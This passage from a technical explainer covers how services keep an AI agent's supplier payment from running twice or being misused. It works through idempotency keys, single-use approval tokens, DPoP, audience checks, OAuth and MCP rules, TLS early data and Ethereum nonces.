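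A key tied to an order avoids that problem. Stripe's example is a key derived from the ID of a shopping cart. For the supplier payment, the harness could use the company's own number for the invoice, which would let it rebuild the key even after losing all its other records. However, an order key can block payments that should go through. Suppose the first attempt fails during execution because the account is short of money, and the manager tops it up. Under v1, a retry with the same key still returns the saved refusal. The client needs a new key for the second attempt, for instance with "attempt 2" added, and should create it only when it knows that the first attempt failed. Similarly, if the company paid the invoice in two instalments of $240, the service would treat the second as a repeat of the first.

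Other clients compute the key from the content of the request. A hash function turns data into a short code, and the same data always gives the same code. Powertools, an AWS library for developers on its cloud, makes keys by hashing either the whole input or chosen parts of it. No one has to store anything before the first attempt, but if the company deliberately orders the same $480 part twice in identical requests, both requests get the same key and the service pays for only one part. Featonby rejects content hashes as a general method for this reason. He argues that two identical requests to create a database table within seconds are probably duplicates, but a customer may well want two identical virtual computers.

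Content hashes can also miss a duplicate. If the model writes the request again and changes the payment note from "Invoice 1042" to "Inv. 1042", a hash of the whole request changes and the service pays twice. Hashing only the payee, the amount and the invoice number solves both problems for invoices, but the resulting hash is effectively an order key.

With sequence numbers like those in Birrell and Nelson's system, the receiver has to remember only the highest one, but requests can be lost when there are several workers. In an example from morling.dev's *On Idempotency Keys*, one worker takes number 100 and another takes 101, but 101 arrives first. The receiver then discards 100 as a duplicate without having processed it. Preventing this requires sending the requests strictly in order, which slows the whole system.

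### Where and for how long a key counts

A service recognises a key only within a certain scope. In Stripe's v2, a repeat is recognised only if it goes to the same API and comes from the same account or sandbox (a test environment). EC2 applies keys separately in each geographic region or, for some requests, in each zone within a region. A client that sends the same request with the same key to two regions gets an instance in each. AWS documents this as intended behaviour, but a harness that switches to another region after a timeout can create a duplicate instance by mistake. Switching to a second payment service is at least as risky, because that service has no record of the first one's keys.

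Keys can also expire. The billing company Chargebee's keys expire after 30 minutes, according to its API documentation. Lead Bank accepts a repeat for 48 hours, after which a client can reuse the key for a different request. Amazon Pay, a payment service for merchants, stores keys indefinitely. Leach suggests keeping keys for about 72 hours, so that if a faulty update on a Friday breaks many requests, the developers can still complete them on Monday.

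| Service or design | Keeps keys for | Enough for a 64-hour gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Chargebee | 30 minutes | No |
| Stripe API v1 | At least 24 hours | Not guaranteed |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | No |
| Leach's Postgres design | About 72 hours | Yes |
| Stripe API v2 | 30 days | Yes |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely | Yes |

Featonby argues against keeping keys forever, partly because a new key might match a very old one. That risk is negligible for random UUIDs, as calculated above, but more serious for order keys, since a company may restart its invoice numbers every January.

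### A payment that times out on a Friday

Suppose the agent sends the payment for invoice 1042 on Friday at 17:00, the request times out, and the harness shuts down for the weekend. The harness restarts on Monday at 09:00, 64 hours later. It saved the idempotency key on Friday, so it can send exactly the same request again. Whether it should depends on which Stripe API it used.

Stripe's v1 and v2 operations can both pay a supplier. *Moving money using OutboundPayment objects* covers the v1 operation, a legacy product that Stripe tells developers not to build on. *Send money to recipients and financial accounts you don't own* covers the v2 operation, whose examples use a preview version of the API. The table shows the total the supplier receives if the harness resends the request on Monday with Friday's key.

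| What happened on Friday | v1, key still stored | v1, key removed | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request never arrived | $480 (no key on record) | $480 (no key on record) | $480 |
| Payment succeeded, reply lost | $480 | $960 | $480 |
| Internal error before any money moved | $0 | $480 | $480 if the work can still succeed |
| Internal error after the money moved | $480 | $960 | $480 |

Under v1, Stripe may have removed the key at any time since Saturday at 17:00, and the harness can't tell in advance whether it has. If the key is gone, Stripe treats a retry as a new request. Stripe therefore advises clients to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request. After that, they should find out what happened to the first payment (reconcile) rather than resend the request with the old key or a new one.

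To reconcile, the harness lists recent payments to this supplier. It can identify the right one most easily if it attached the invoice number on Friday as metadata, which is extra information that Stripe stores with a payment. The harness can't add the number on Monday, because Stripe accepts metadata for these payments only at creation.

If the payment's status is "posted", the money has left the account, and the agent should not pay again. Nor should it pay again if the status is "processing". An ordinary US bank transfer takes one or two business days, so a payment made late on Friday may still be processing on Monday morning, and a check that looked only for posted payments would miss it. If the status is "failed", "canceled" or "returned", the money is back with the company, and a new payment with a new key may be appropriate. If the harness finds no payment and can't establish what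 happened, Stripe advises contacting its support staff before repeating the operation.

Under v2, the harness can resend the request for 30 days from Friday. If Friday's payment succeeded, Stripe returns that payment's current state and doesn't make a second one. If the payment failed partway, Stripe tries to finish it.

Checking whether a payment already exists is less reliable under v2, however. According to Stripe, the main v1 lists update as soon as a change happens, while v2 lists may lag by default. A harness that lost its key over the weekend could miss a recent v2 payment if it checked the list only once, although a payment from Friday should normally have appeared by Monday. If the harness skipped the check and sent the request with a new key, either API would treat it as a new payment, and the supplier could end up with $960.

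The key also doesn't extend the manager's approval. If Friday's approval token was valid for ten minutes, it expired long before Monday. A payment service that checks the token before looking up the key would refuse the retry, even if the retry would only have returned the result of a payment already made.

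## How does a service accept an approval once and refuse it afterwards?

An idempotency key doesn't prevent reuse of an approval, because the agent can attach the token for invoice 1042 to a new request with a new key. To pay only once, the service must check whether the token has already been used.

### Three ways to check that a token is fresh

One way is for the issuer to write the time of the approval into the token and for the service to refuse any token older than, say, five minutes. The service doesn't have to remember anything, but its clock has to agree roughly with the issuer's, and a copy of the token works any number of times until the five minutes are up. IETF's *RFC 9846*, the current standard for TLS (the protocol that encrypts most web traffic), suggests a window of about ten seconds for this kind of check on internet clients, but warns that even this could allow billions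 of replays.

The service can also use a challenge, in which it sends the client an unpredictable nonce to include in the data it signs. A request recorded earlier won't contain the new nonce. This adds a network round trip, and the service has to be able to recognise the nonces it issued. The nonce also doesn't fit easily into the approval itself, because the issuer signs the token when the manager clicks "approve", possibly before anyone has contacted the payment service. It has to go into a separate signature that the harness makes when it sends the request.

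The service can also record the identifier of every token it accepts and refuse any token whose identifier is already on record. This stops even an exact copy that arrives a millisecond later. A challenge does the same if the service deletes each nonce after one use, but that also requires keeping a record. The record must survive a crash, and all the service's servers must share it. Most designs combine the record with an expiry time, because the service can then delete the identifiers of expired tokens, which it would refuse anyway.

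### The jti field needs a record behind it

In a JWT, the identifier goes in the optional jti field. *JSON Web Token (JWT) RFC7519*, the standard that defines the format, requires issuers to choose values with a negligible chance of an accidental match. The definition states that the field "can be used to prevent the JWT from being replayed" but gives no procedure. In *How to use jti claim in a JWT*, a developer asks whether this means storing every identifier already used. The service does need to store each one, at least until the token expires, because otherwise it will accept the same token again.

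The service also has to look up the identifier and record it in one indivisible (atomic) step. Suppose it used two steps, and two copies of the request for invoice 1042 arrived five milliseconds apart. The second process could look up the identifier before the first had recorded it. Both would find no record and pay, and the supplier would get $960. A database that allows only one row for each combination of issuer and identifier prevents this, as it does for idempotency keys.

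pokej6 (2022), in *Race condition when issuing access token from authorization code*, reported this kind of bug in open-source software for OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. When the person agrees, an authorization server gives the program a short-lived authorization code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The software cancelled each code only after generating the token, so several simultaneous requests could each get one. The developers of Taler, a payment system, prevent this by deleting the record behind the code in the same step that creates the token. A replay then finds no matching record.

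### DPoP ties a token to a key

A record of used tokens doesn't stop a thief who presents a stolen token before the harness does. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define a defence against this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The client, here the harness, creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one to itself. The issuer ties the token to the public key. Each time the harness presents the token, it also signs a small JWT, called a proof, with the private key. For a payment request, the proof would contain:

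- jti, a new identifier for this proof
- htm, the HTTP method, here POST
- htu, the web address of the request, without any query part
- iat, the time at which the harness created the proof
- ath, a hash of the token
- nonce, a value supplied by the payment service, if the service requires one

The service checks that the proof's signature is valid, that its method, address and token hash match the request, that it is recent, and that its key is the one tied to the token. Somebody who copies only the token from a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof. Somebody who also copies the proof can use the pair only at the same address, for the seconds or minutes during which the service accepts the proof. If the service records each proof's jti, it rejects any proof that has already been used.

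The DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain the payee and the amount. DPoP relies on TLS to protect the body in transit. The approval token therefore still has to name the payee, the amount and the invoice.

A proof's timestamp comes from the client's own clock, so a client can sign proofs with future dates. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who does this on a bank computer and copies the proofs to a machine outside the bank's audit controls. A server-issued nonce addresses this weakness because nobody can sign a nonce that the server has not issued yet. When a request arrives without a required nonce, the service returns an HTTP 401 with a nonce, and the client signs a new proof and tries again. The service can avoid the extra trip next time by including a new nonce in its successful reply. Unlike an ordinary nonce, this one may appear in many requests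 until the server replaces it. It therefore limits the age of a proof, but the service still needs the jti to make each proof single-use.

Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every attempt, even a harmless retry, because a server that tracks the jti would refuse the old proof. A record of proofs therefore can't identify a retry as a repeat. DPoP makes it much harder for a thief to replay the payment, but it doesn't stop the harness from paying twice. To prevent that, the payment service has to check the approval token's jti, which stays the same in every attempt.

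### How many identifiers the service must keep

Suppose a payment service receives 500 approval tokens a second, each valid for 300 seconds, and accepts them for up to 60 seconds after expiry because clocks differ. It has to remember each token's identifier for 360 seconds, so it holds 500 × 360 = 180,000 entries at a time. If each entry contains a 32-byte hash of the identifier and an 8-byte expiry time, the record takes about 7 MB before the database's own overhead. If the service also accepts tokens dated up to 60 seconds in the future, a token can be usable for 420 seconds and the record grows to 210,000 entries. If tokens never expired, the service could never delete an entry, and the record would grow by 43 million entries a day.

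The record's size is easy to manage, but entries must not disappear early. A service will accept used tokens again if it drops their entries when memory runs short, or if it keeps the record only in memory and restarts. The IETF's TLS standard recommends that a freshly started server refuse the requests its record is meant to protect until the recording window no longer covers any time before the restart. For the payment service, that would mean six minutes without approved payments after each restart, so keeping the record on disk seems better.

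The TLS standard also permits Bloom filters, compact records that occasionally flag a new value as a repeat. In TLS, this error only slows down one connection, but with the same error a payment service would refuse an unused approval.

### Two servers with separate records

Suppose a load balancer sends the first request for invoice 1042 to server A and the retry to server B, and each server keeps its own record of used tokens. Server B has no record of this token, so it pays again. Ten such servers could pay the supplier ten times on one token, for a total of $4,800. Copying entries between the servers helps only if the copy arrives before the retry. If copying takes 200 milliseconds, two requests sent 50 milliseconds apart can both succeed.

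Fett and colleagues concede that strict single use may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no state. A payment service can solve this with one shared record that every server must write to before paying. That adds a network call to each payment, and no payment can go ahead when the record is unreachable.

The TLS standard describes an alternative in which only one group of servers, called a zone, accepts a given session ticket. A payment service could likewise use each token's jti to assign it to one server. The servers would not need to coordinate, but an approval would be unusable while its server was down. Letting another server take over without the failed server's entries would reintroduce the race.

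### A lost reply with a single-use token

Even if the service keeps a perfect record of the approvals it has accepted, a lost reply causes a problem. When the harness retries the payment for invoice 1042, it needs the result of the first request. An idempotency key requires the service to return that result, but replay protection requires it to refuse the repeat.

Suppose the service marks the token as used and then debits $480, but the reply is lost. The harness retries with the same token, and the service refuses it. The supplier has the money, but the harness has received only a timeout and a refusal. If the agent concludes that the payment failed and gets a new approval from the manager, the supplier may receive a second $480.

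If the server crashes between the two steps, the harness gets the same refusal, even though the supplier has received nothing and the manager's approval can no longer be used.

If the service pays first and marks the token as used afterwards, it can pay twice if it crashes between the two steps or receives two copies of the request at the same time. The table gives the total paid after one retry with the same token.

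| What happens | Token marked before the payment | Token marked after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost, no crash | $480, retry refused | $480, retry refused |
| Crash between the two steps | $0, retry refused | $960 |
| Two copies arrive together | $480, one copy refused | Up to $960 |

Marking the token first is safer for the company's money, but the order doesn't help the harness learn what happened.

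### Recording the token and the payment together

The way out is to save the used token and the payment in one transaction and to give the stored result to a caller entitled to it. When the payment is a change in the service's own database, the service could work like this:

1. It authenticates the caller, for example with a DPoP proof, and verifies the token's signature.
2. It looks up the token's jti. If there is a record with the same caller and the same parameters, it returns the stored result. If either differs, it refuses.
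3. If there is no record, it checks that the token has not expired and that it covers this payment.
4. In one transaction, it inserts the record, debits the account and stores the result. If another process has just inserted the same jti, the transaction fails and the service returns to step 2.

If the server crashes during step 4, the token is still unused and a retry can make the payment. If the money has to go through another bank, the transaction can instead mark the token as used and save a pending payment together, and the service then completes the payment in stages, as in Leach's design.

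The conditions in step 2 separate the cases that a plain "already used" error treats alike.

| Second request with the token for invoice 1042 | Caller | Parameters | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness retries after a timeout | Same | Same | Stored result |
| Agent pays invoice 1042 again later | Same | Same | Stored result |
| Agent tries to pay invoice 1057 | Same | Different | Refusal |
| Thief presents a copy from a log | Different | Any | Refusal |

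If the service didn't check the caller, a thief with a copied token couldn't move money but could read the stored response, which might contain account details.

The service looks up the record before it checks the expiry time, so a harness that comes back on Monday with Friday's token can still get Friday's result. To allow this, the service has to keep results for much longer than 360 seconds. At 500 payments a second, 24 hours of results come to 43 million entries, compared with 180,000 for replay protection alone. But deleting a result is less dangerous than deleting an ordinary idempotency key, because the service would refuse a late retry with an expired token instead of paying again. The harness would then have to use a read-back to check whether the payment had gone through.

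If one approval allows exactly one payment, the jti can serve as the idempotency key. An approval for two instalments of $240 would need a separate key for each instalment, as well as a limit on the total.

### Authorization codes

OAuth has the same conflict between refusing replays and allowing retries. RFC 6749, the OAuth 2.0 standard from 2012, requires the authorization server to refuse a code presented a second time and recommends revoking the tokens already issued for it. If the server's first reply was lost, a legitimate client that retries gets no token, and the server may revoke the token it sent in that reply. The user then has to approve the request again.

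Many implementations skip the revocation and leave the access token valid, and the certification test only gives a warning, according to *query over certification test for access tokens being revoked*, a bug tracker entry. The test is for FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth.

Narayanan (2021), in *Authorization code reuse and OAuth 2.1*, joined a dispute in the IETF working group over whether OAuth 2.1 should still require each authorization code to be used only once. Aaron Parecki, an editor of OAuth 2.1, argued that PKCE already provided the same security. With PKCE, the program sends a hash of a secret at the start and must reveal the secret when it exchanges the code, so a stolen code is useless by itself. Pieter Kasselman of Microsoft objected that an attacker might find both the code and the secret in a log. Annabelle Backman argued for allowing a code to be reused, because connections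 fail, servers crash and users press the refresh button. Narayanan had run into these problems in practice and wanted single use to be optional.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft from October, still requires the server to return an access token at most once for each code. If a code is used again, the server should revoke the earlier tokens only if the second request is otherwise valid, including the PKCE secret. Without this condition, someone who had stolen only the code could get the legitimate program's tokens revoked by sending an invalid request.

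A payment service needs to check the caller and the amount before it marks an approval token as used. Otherwise, a thief who can't make a payment with the manager's approval can still invalidate it.

### Refresh tokens and grace periods

Access tokens are short-lived, so a program often also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Under refresh token rotation, each exchange also replaces the refresh token and makes the old one invalid. If a thief copies a refresh token and both the thief and the program use it, one of them will present a token that the server has already replaced. The server can't tell which of them sent it, so it cancels the whole chain of tokens. In an example from Auth0, a login service, when a thief tries to reuse the first refresh token, the server also invalidates the second, which the legitimate program holds.

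If a server issues new tokens but its reply is lost, the client still has only the old refresh token. When the client retries with that token, the request can look exactly like one from a thief. A developer describes this in *Refresh token grace period*, a post on Auth0's forum. The request timed out, Auth0 had apparently issued the new tokens anyway, and it refused the retry.

Several vendors therefore allow a grace period during which the old token still works, but they treat a repeat differently:

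- Connect2id, which makes an OAuth server, introduced a five-second grace period in July 2023. In the log it gives as an example, the server issues an access token in response to the repeat.
- WorkOS's *Session resilience* describes a service that returns the same new tokens again, which is the stored-result approach.
- Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* explains that only the most recently replaced token qualifies. An older one triggers the cancellation of the whole chain, even within the grace period.

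*Graceful refresh token rotation* describes Ory's grace period as "a workaround, not a best practice", for use only when nobody can fix the client. Ory is concerned because it relies on single use to detect a stolen token.

A few seconds may also be too short to help. In *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, a participant on the OAuth mailing list points out that a background program may ignore one failed refresh and try again hours later. The participant describes a scheme without a time limit. If the client presents the old token again, the server treats the earlier reply as lost and issues another replacement. When the client later uses that replacement, the request confirms that it arrived, and the old token should not appear again.

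Under rotation, a server replaces the refresh token at each use, so a lost reply can leave the client with an invalid one. To avoid this, Hardt and colleagues suggest tying the refresh token to the client's key instead, for example with DPoP, so that the server doesn't have to replace it each time.

A second access token does little harm if the honest client receives it, because it gives the client no new access. Carrying out a payment a second time, however, costs $480. A payment service could therefore copy WorkOS's grace period only if it doesn't carry out the payment again when the request is repeated.

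### Early data in TLS 1.3

In TLS 1.3, refusing a duplicate can lead to a second payment. Before two computers exchange data over TLS, they normally spend at least one round trip on a handshake to agree on keys. A client that has recently connected to the same server can skip this wait and send its first request immediately, as "early data". The server has not yet contributed anything new to the connection, so nothing in the early data proves that it is fresh. An attacker on the network can copy the encrypted bytes and send them again without being able to read them.

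The IETF published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446 in 2018 and replaced that text with RFC 9846 in July 2026 (IETF, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). The current standard still tells clients to send data early only if they consider it safe to replay. *Using Early Data in HTTP* (Thomson, Nottingham and Tarreau, 2018) forbids clients from sending a request early if its method can change something, as POST can. A server can reject an early request as too risky by returning the code 425 (Too Early), and the client then sends the request again after the handshake.

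Thomson and colleagues also describe an attack that works even though a server detects the duplicate. Suppose a harness breaks the rule and sends the payment for invoice 1042 as early data:

1. The attacker holds up the connection to server A and sends a copy of the early data to server B.
2. Server B accepts the copy and pays the supplier.
3. The attacker lets the original connection continue. Server A recognises the early data as a duplicate and rejects it, but completes the handshake.
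4. The harness learns that the server rejected its early data and automatically sends the request again.
5. Server A treats this as a new request and pays the supplier a second time.

The replay check in step 3 worked as intended, and the harness's retry caused the second payment. According to the TLS standard, TLS can't prevent this, and any application whose clients retry needs its own protection. An idempotency key inside the request would prevent the second payment if both servers checked it against the same record.

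### Ethereum's account nonces

Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people transfer digital money, uses a counter instead of a list of identifiers. Each ordinary account has a number, called its nonce, and every transaction from the account must carry the current number. When the network executes the transaction, it raises the number by one in the same step. Suppose the company's account is at 7 and the harness signs a $480 payment with nonce 7. Even if the harness sends copies of the signed transaction to a hundred computers, only one copy can execute, because executing it moves the account to 8.

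The network needs only one number per account to reject repeats. The sender can still look up the result on the public ledger using the transaction's hash, which it can calculate before sending.

The nonce also lets the sender deal with late commits. If the payment is stuck, the harness can sign a different transaction with nonce 7, such as a transfer of zero to the company's own account, and offer a higher fee. Only one of the two can execute. If the replacement executes and its block becomes final, the original payment can never go through. If the original executes first, the supplier has been paid once. This kind of cancellation would get around Li's Proposition 1, but an ordinary payment service may not offer it.

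In return, the account's transactions have to execute in strict order. A payment with nonce 8 can't go through until the one with nonce 7 has, so one stuck payment delays all the later ones, and parallel workers have to coordinate which nonces they use. The protection also depends on the harness reusing the same nonce when it retries a payment. If it signs the payment for invoice 1042 again with nonce 8 after a timeout, both transactions are valid and the supplier can receive $960.

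## What keeps an approval for one target from being used on another?

The token has to name its target, and the service has to check that target. A record of used approvals doesn't stop the agent from presenting the unused token for invoice 1042 to the wrong payment service or attaching it to a payment for invoice 1057.

Suppose the company has accounts with two payment services, Alder and Birch, which trust the same issuer. The manager approves the payment through Alder.

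### The aud field

A JWT names its target service in the aud (audience) field. The issuer would put Alder's identifier, typically a web address, in that field. The standard, *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), requires a service to reject a token if the field doesn't contain that service's own identifier. Birch would find only Alder's identifier and refuse to pay.

The audience field can hold one identifier or several. Services compare identifiers exactly, so a difference in capitalization or a trailing slash prevents a match. When such a mismatch blocks a legitimate payment, a developer may be tempted to loosen the check. If Alder accepted any audience that began with "alder.example", it would also accept a token meant for "alder.example.net", which may belong to someone else.

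The aud field is optional, and the duty to reject a token applies only if the field is present. Alder and Birch therefore each need their own rule to refuse tokens without it.

### Requesting a token for one service

An issuer can fill in the right audience only if it knows where the client plans to use the token. OAuth requests already had a "scope" parameter, but scopes usually describe a type of access, such as reading email, rather than the service being accessed. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) added a "resource" parameter, which holds the address of the service.

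Suppose the agent has to read invoices in the company's accounting service and pay them through Alder. Following the pattern in RFC 8707, the harness would get two tokens:

1. It asks the authorization server for access to both services, with one resource parameter for each, and the manager agrees.
2. It exchanges the resulting authorization code for an access token, naming only the accounting service. The server returns a token for that audience and a refresh token that covers both services.
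3. When it needs to pay, it sends the refresh token and names only Alder. The server returns a second access token, with Alder as its audience.

If the server doesn't know or accept the address, it returns the error "invalid_target".

The harness could also request one token for both services, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this. If it requests two scopes (reading invoices and making payments) at two services, it is requesting four permissions, and the agent needs only two of them. The accounting service could also use the token it received to make payments at Alder.

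If Alder keeps many companies' accounts at one address, the resource value should include the part that identifies the company. Otherwise, a token for one company's account might work on another's.

Under RFC 8707, a client may be unable to tell which service its token is for. According to IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), the authorization server doesn't have to confirm this, and servers respond to the resource parameter in different ways. A later draft of that proposal, McGuinness and Hanson's *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (2026), would have the server return the resource value with the token so that the client can check it before sending the token anywhere.

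IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700) recommends that issuers restrict each access token to one service or, if that isn't feasible, to a small set. It requires the receiving service to check on every request that the token was meant for it, and to refuse the request if it wasn't. RFC 9700 describes an attacker who controls a service and collects the tokens that clients send there. If each token names only that service, the attacker can't use it at another service, such as Alder. DPoP would also stop this attacker, because they don't have the client's private key.

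### A tool server that forwards its client's token

Agents often reach outside services through a tool server, a program that turns tool calls into requests to those services. Many harnesses and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, puts downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month.

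A tool server can become what security engineers call a confused deputy when someone who lacks a permission gets the server to use its own. In the original case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler was allowed to write usage statistics to a protected directory, and it also let users choose a file for debugging output. A user who could not write to the billing file in that directory entered its name as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

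A tool server may forward the harness's token unchanged to Alder instead of getting a token of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough. Alder may then trust the request because it comes from a known tool server, or assume that the tool server has already checked the token. A thief with a stolen token can also send it through the tool server to disguise the source of a request. Passthrough weakens any limit that the tool server enforces, such as a maximum number of payments per hour, because a client can send the same token directly to Alder. Alder's logs may also fail to show which program really sent a request.

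The alternative is to use two tokens. The harness presents a token whose audience is the tool server, and the tool server calls Alder with a separate token whose audience is Alder. However, the tool server could then use its own token to make payments for any client that sends it a request, so it still has to check what each client may do.

Model Context Protocol also describes an attack in which a user's consent to one client benefits another. Suppose the tool server identifies itself to Alder's authorization server with the same client ID, whichever harness it is working for:

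1. The manager approves access once, and Alder's authorization server stores a cookie in the manager's browser so that it needn't ask again.
2. An attacker registers a client with the tool server and sends the manager a link that starts a new request.
3. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The tool server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to use the tool server as the manager.

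The cookie recorded consent for the tool server but not for a particular client behind it. To prevent the attack, the tool server must ask the user about each client separately, before it contacts Alder's authorization server. Its consent page must name the client and show the address that will receive the code.

*Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design record for a tool server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, reports a real case of token passthrough, in which the server was passing its clients' tokens directly to Nextcloud. The developers planned two replacements. As an option, the server would exchange each token it receives for a new one meant for Nextcloud. By default, each token would list both the tool server and Nextcloud as audiences. The default seems weaker, because a copied token would pass Nextcloud's audience check no matter who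 sent it.

### What MCP requires now

The newest version of the MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan the next one for 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) set these rules:

- The client must name the tool server in the resource parameter whenever it requests authorization or a token, even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter.
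- The tool server must reject any token that the issuer did not intend for it.
- The tool server must not forward the client's token. To call another service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.

The first rule is not new, as the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) already contained it.

The rules have large exceptions. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a tool server can conform to the specification without checking tokens. A tool server that runs on the user's computer and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of following these rules. If those credentials include a key to the company's Alder account, the harness sends no token, so the tool server has no audience to check.

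It is also unclear how the manager's approval should reach Alder through a tool server. The ban on forwarding is in the rules for access tokens, which let a client use a tool server in general. An approval token that names Alder as its audience and is passed as an ordinary tool argument arguably falls outside the ban. But the specification also forbids tool servers to "accept or transit any other tokens", and a strict reader could apply that to approvals.

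### The 2025 disclosure about ambiguous audiences

An audience check can fail even when both sides carry it out, if they disagree about a service's identifier. Some OAuth clients prove their identity to the authorization server with a signed JWT, known as a client assertion, instead of a password. The JWT's aud field names the authorization server, but the older standards allowed several values for the same server, including its general identifier and the address where it issues tokens.

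Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found that an attacker could exploit this choice. A client may work with several authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-27370*, an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes how the malicious server could trick the client into signing an assertion with an honest server's identifier as the audience. The malicious server could then use the assertion to impersonate the client to the honest server, which would find a valid signature and its own identifier in the aud field. INCIBE rates the severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10.

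The researchers discovered the flaw while analysing OpenID Federation, a related identity standard. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (25 February 2025) reported no known compromises. According to the *OSW 2026 Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026), the first draft of a correction had appeared on 27 January 2025, the day the OAuth working group held a special call about the flaw.

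That draft became Jones, Campbell and colleagues (2026), *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication*, which revises RFC 7523. A client assertion must now have exactly one audience, the authorization server's issuer identifier, and the server must reject any other assertion. The update uses this identifier because clients already have to verify it when they download a server's settings, but can't directly verify the other addresses listed there. The progress report also considers using a different identifier for each address, but this would give one server many names and might fail when several servers share an address.

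The IESG, the body that approves IETF standards, has approved the revision, which was in the queue for final editing in May 2026. Updated clients will work with both old and new servers, but a server that enforces the new rule may reject clients that haven't been updated, so updating clients first is safer. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft addition to RFC 9700, covers this and other recently discovered attacks.

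The same mistake is possible with payment approvals. If the harness requests an approval token for whatever identifier a payment service reports about itself, a dishonest service could report Alder's identifier, receive the token, and use it at Alder. The harness should instead take the identifier from settings that the company has checked.

### Ethereum before chain identifiers

Ethereum transactions once did not specify which blockchain they were intended for. In July 2016, the Ethereum blockchain split in two after a dispute over whether to reverse a large theft. The two chains, now called Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, shared their history up to that point, so every existing account had the same key, balance and nonce on both.

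A signed transaction included the recipient, the amount and the nonce, but not the chain. If the company's account was at nonce 7 on both chains and it paid the supplier on Ethereum, anyone could copy the signed transaction to Ethereum Classic, where it was also valid, and the company would lose coins there too. The nonce didn't prevent this because each chain kept its own count, much as Alder and Birch keep separate records of used tokens.

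Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed a remedy called EIP-155 in October 2016, and Ethereum adopted it the next month. Until then, the sender signed a hash of six fields: the nonce, two fee settings, the recipient, the amount and any attached data. EIP-155 adds the chain's identifier and two zeros to the data being hashed. Ethereum's identifier is 1 and Ethereum Classic's is 61.

The signature also includes a number called v, which used to be 27 or 28. Under EIP-155, v is twice the chain identifier plus 35 or 36, which gives 37 or 38 for Ethereum and 157 or 158 for Ethereum Classic. A computer on Ethereum Classic can therefore use v = 37 to identify a transaction as belonging to another chain. If an attacker changed v to 157, the computer would calculate the hash with Ethereum Classic's chain identifier, 61, instead of Ethereum's, 1, and the signature would no longer match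 the company's account.

EIP-155 left the old signature format valid, so it protected only those who used the new one. If a chain splits again and both halves keep the same identifier, transactions are valid on both.

### From the service to the invoice

Neither a chain identifier nor the aud field specifies which bill to pay. If the token names only Alder, the agent can use it there for invoice 1057. RFC 9700 therefore also recommends restricting access tokens to particular resources and actions, and the service has to check these restrictions on every request. The agent can request such a token with the "authorization_details" parameter, defined in a 2023 OAuth extension (RFC 9396). One example in that extension specifies a payment of €123.50, the merchant and the merchant's bank account.

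An approval can be bound to its target at four levels.

| Level | For invoice 1042 | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Alder | Paying through Birch |
| Operation | Pay a supplier | Using the approval to add a new payee |
| Object | Payee, $480, invoice 1042 | Paying invoice 1057 |
| Version of the object | The invoice as the manager saw it | Paying after someone changes the bank details |

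The next table compares three tokens for the manager's approval. All are unused and unexpired, and both payment services check every field in a token. The payee field holds the supplier's number in the company's records.

| Request | Token names only Alder | Token names payee, amount and invoice | Token names all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 for invoice 1042 through Alder | Paid | Paid | Paid |
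| $480 for invoice 1042 through Birch | Refused | Paid | Refused |
| $480 for invoice 1057 through Alder | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $4,800 for invoice 1042 through Alder | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $480 to a different payee through Alder | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $480 for invoice 1042 through Alder after a change of bank details | Paid | Paid | Paid |

The token that names only Alder allows one payment of any amount to anyone. The token that names the payee, amount and invoice permits only the right payment, but Alder and Birch would each accept it once, so the supplier could receive $960.

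The extra fields help only if the payment service recognizes them. By default, the JWT standard requires software to ignore any field it doesn't recognize. If the issuer adds an "invoice" field that Alder's software doesn't recognize, Alder can pay invoice 1057 with the token for 1042 and still conform to the standard. The issuer and Alder have to agree on the fields in advance, and Alder has to refuse tokens that lack them.

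Alder also has to use the same values it checked. Suppose a request has 1042 in its invoice field and 1057 in its free-text reference for the supplier. If Alder checks the invoice field against the token but sends the supplier the free-text reference, the supplier records the disputed invoice as paid. It is safer for Alder to fill in the payee, amount and reference from the token.

### Checking that the invoice has not changed

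All three tokens in the table fail in the last row. The manager approved a payment to a supplier whose bank details then changed, perhaps because the supplier switched banks or a fraudster edited the record.

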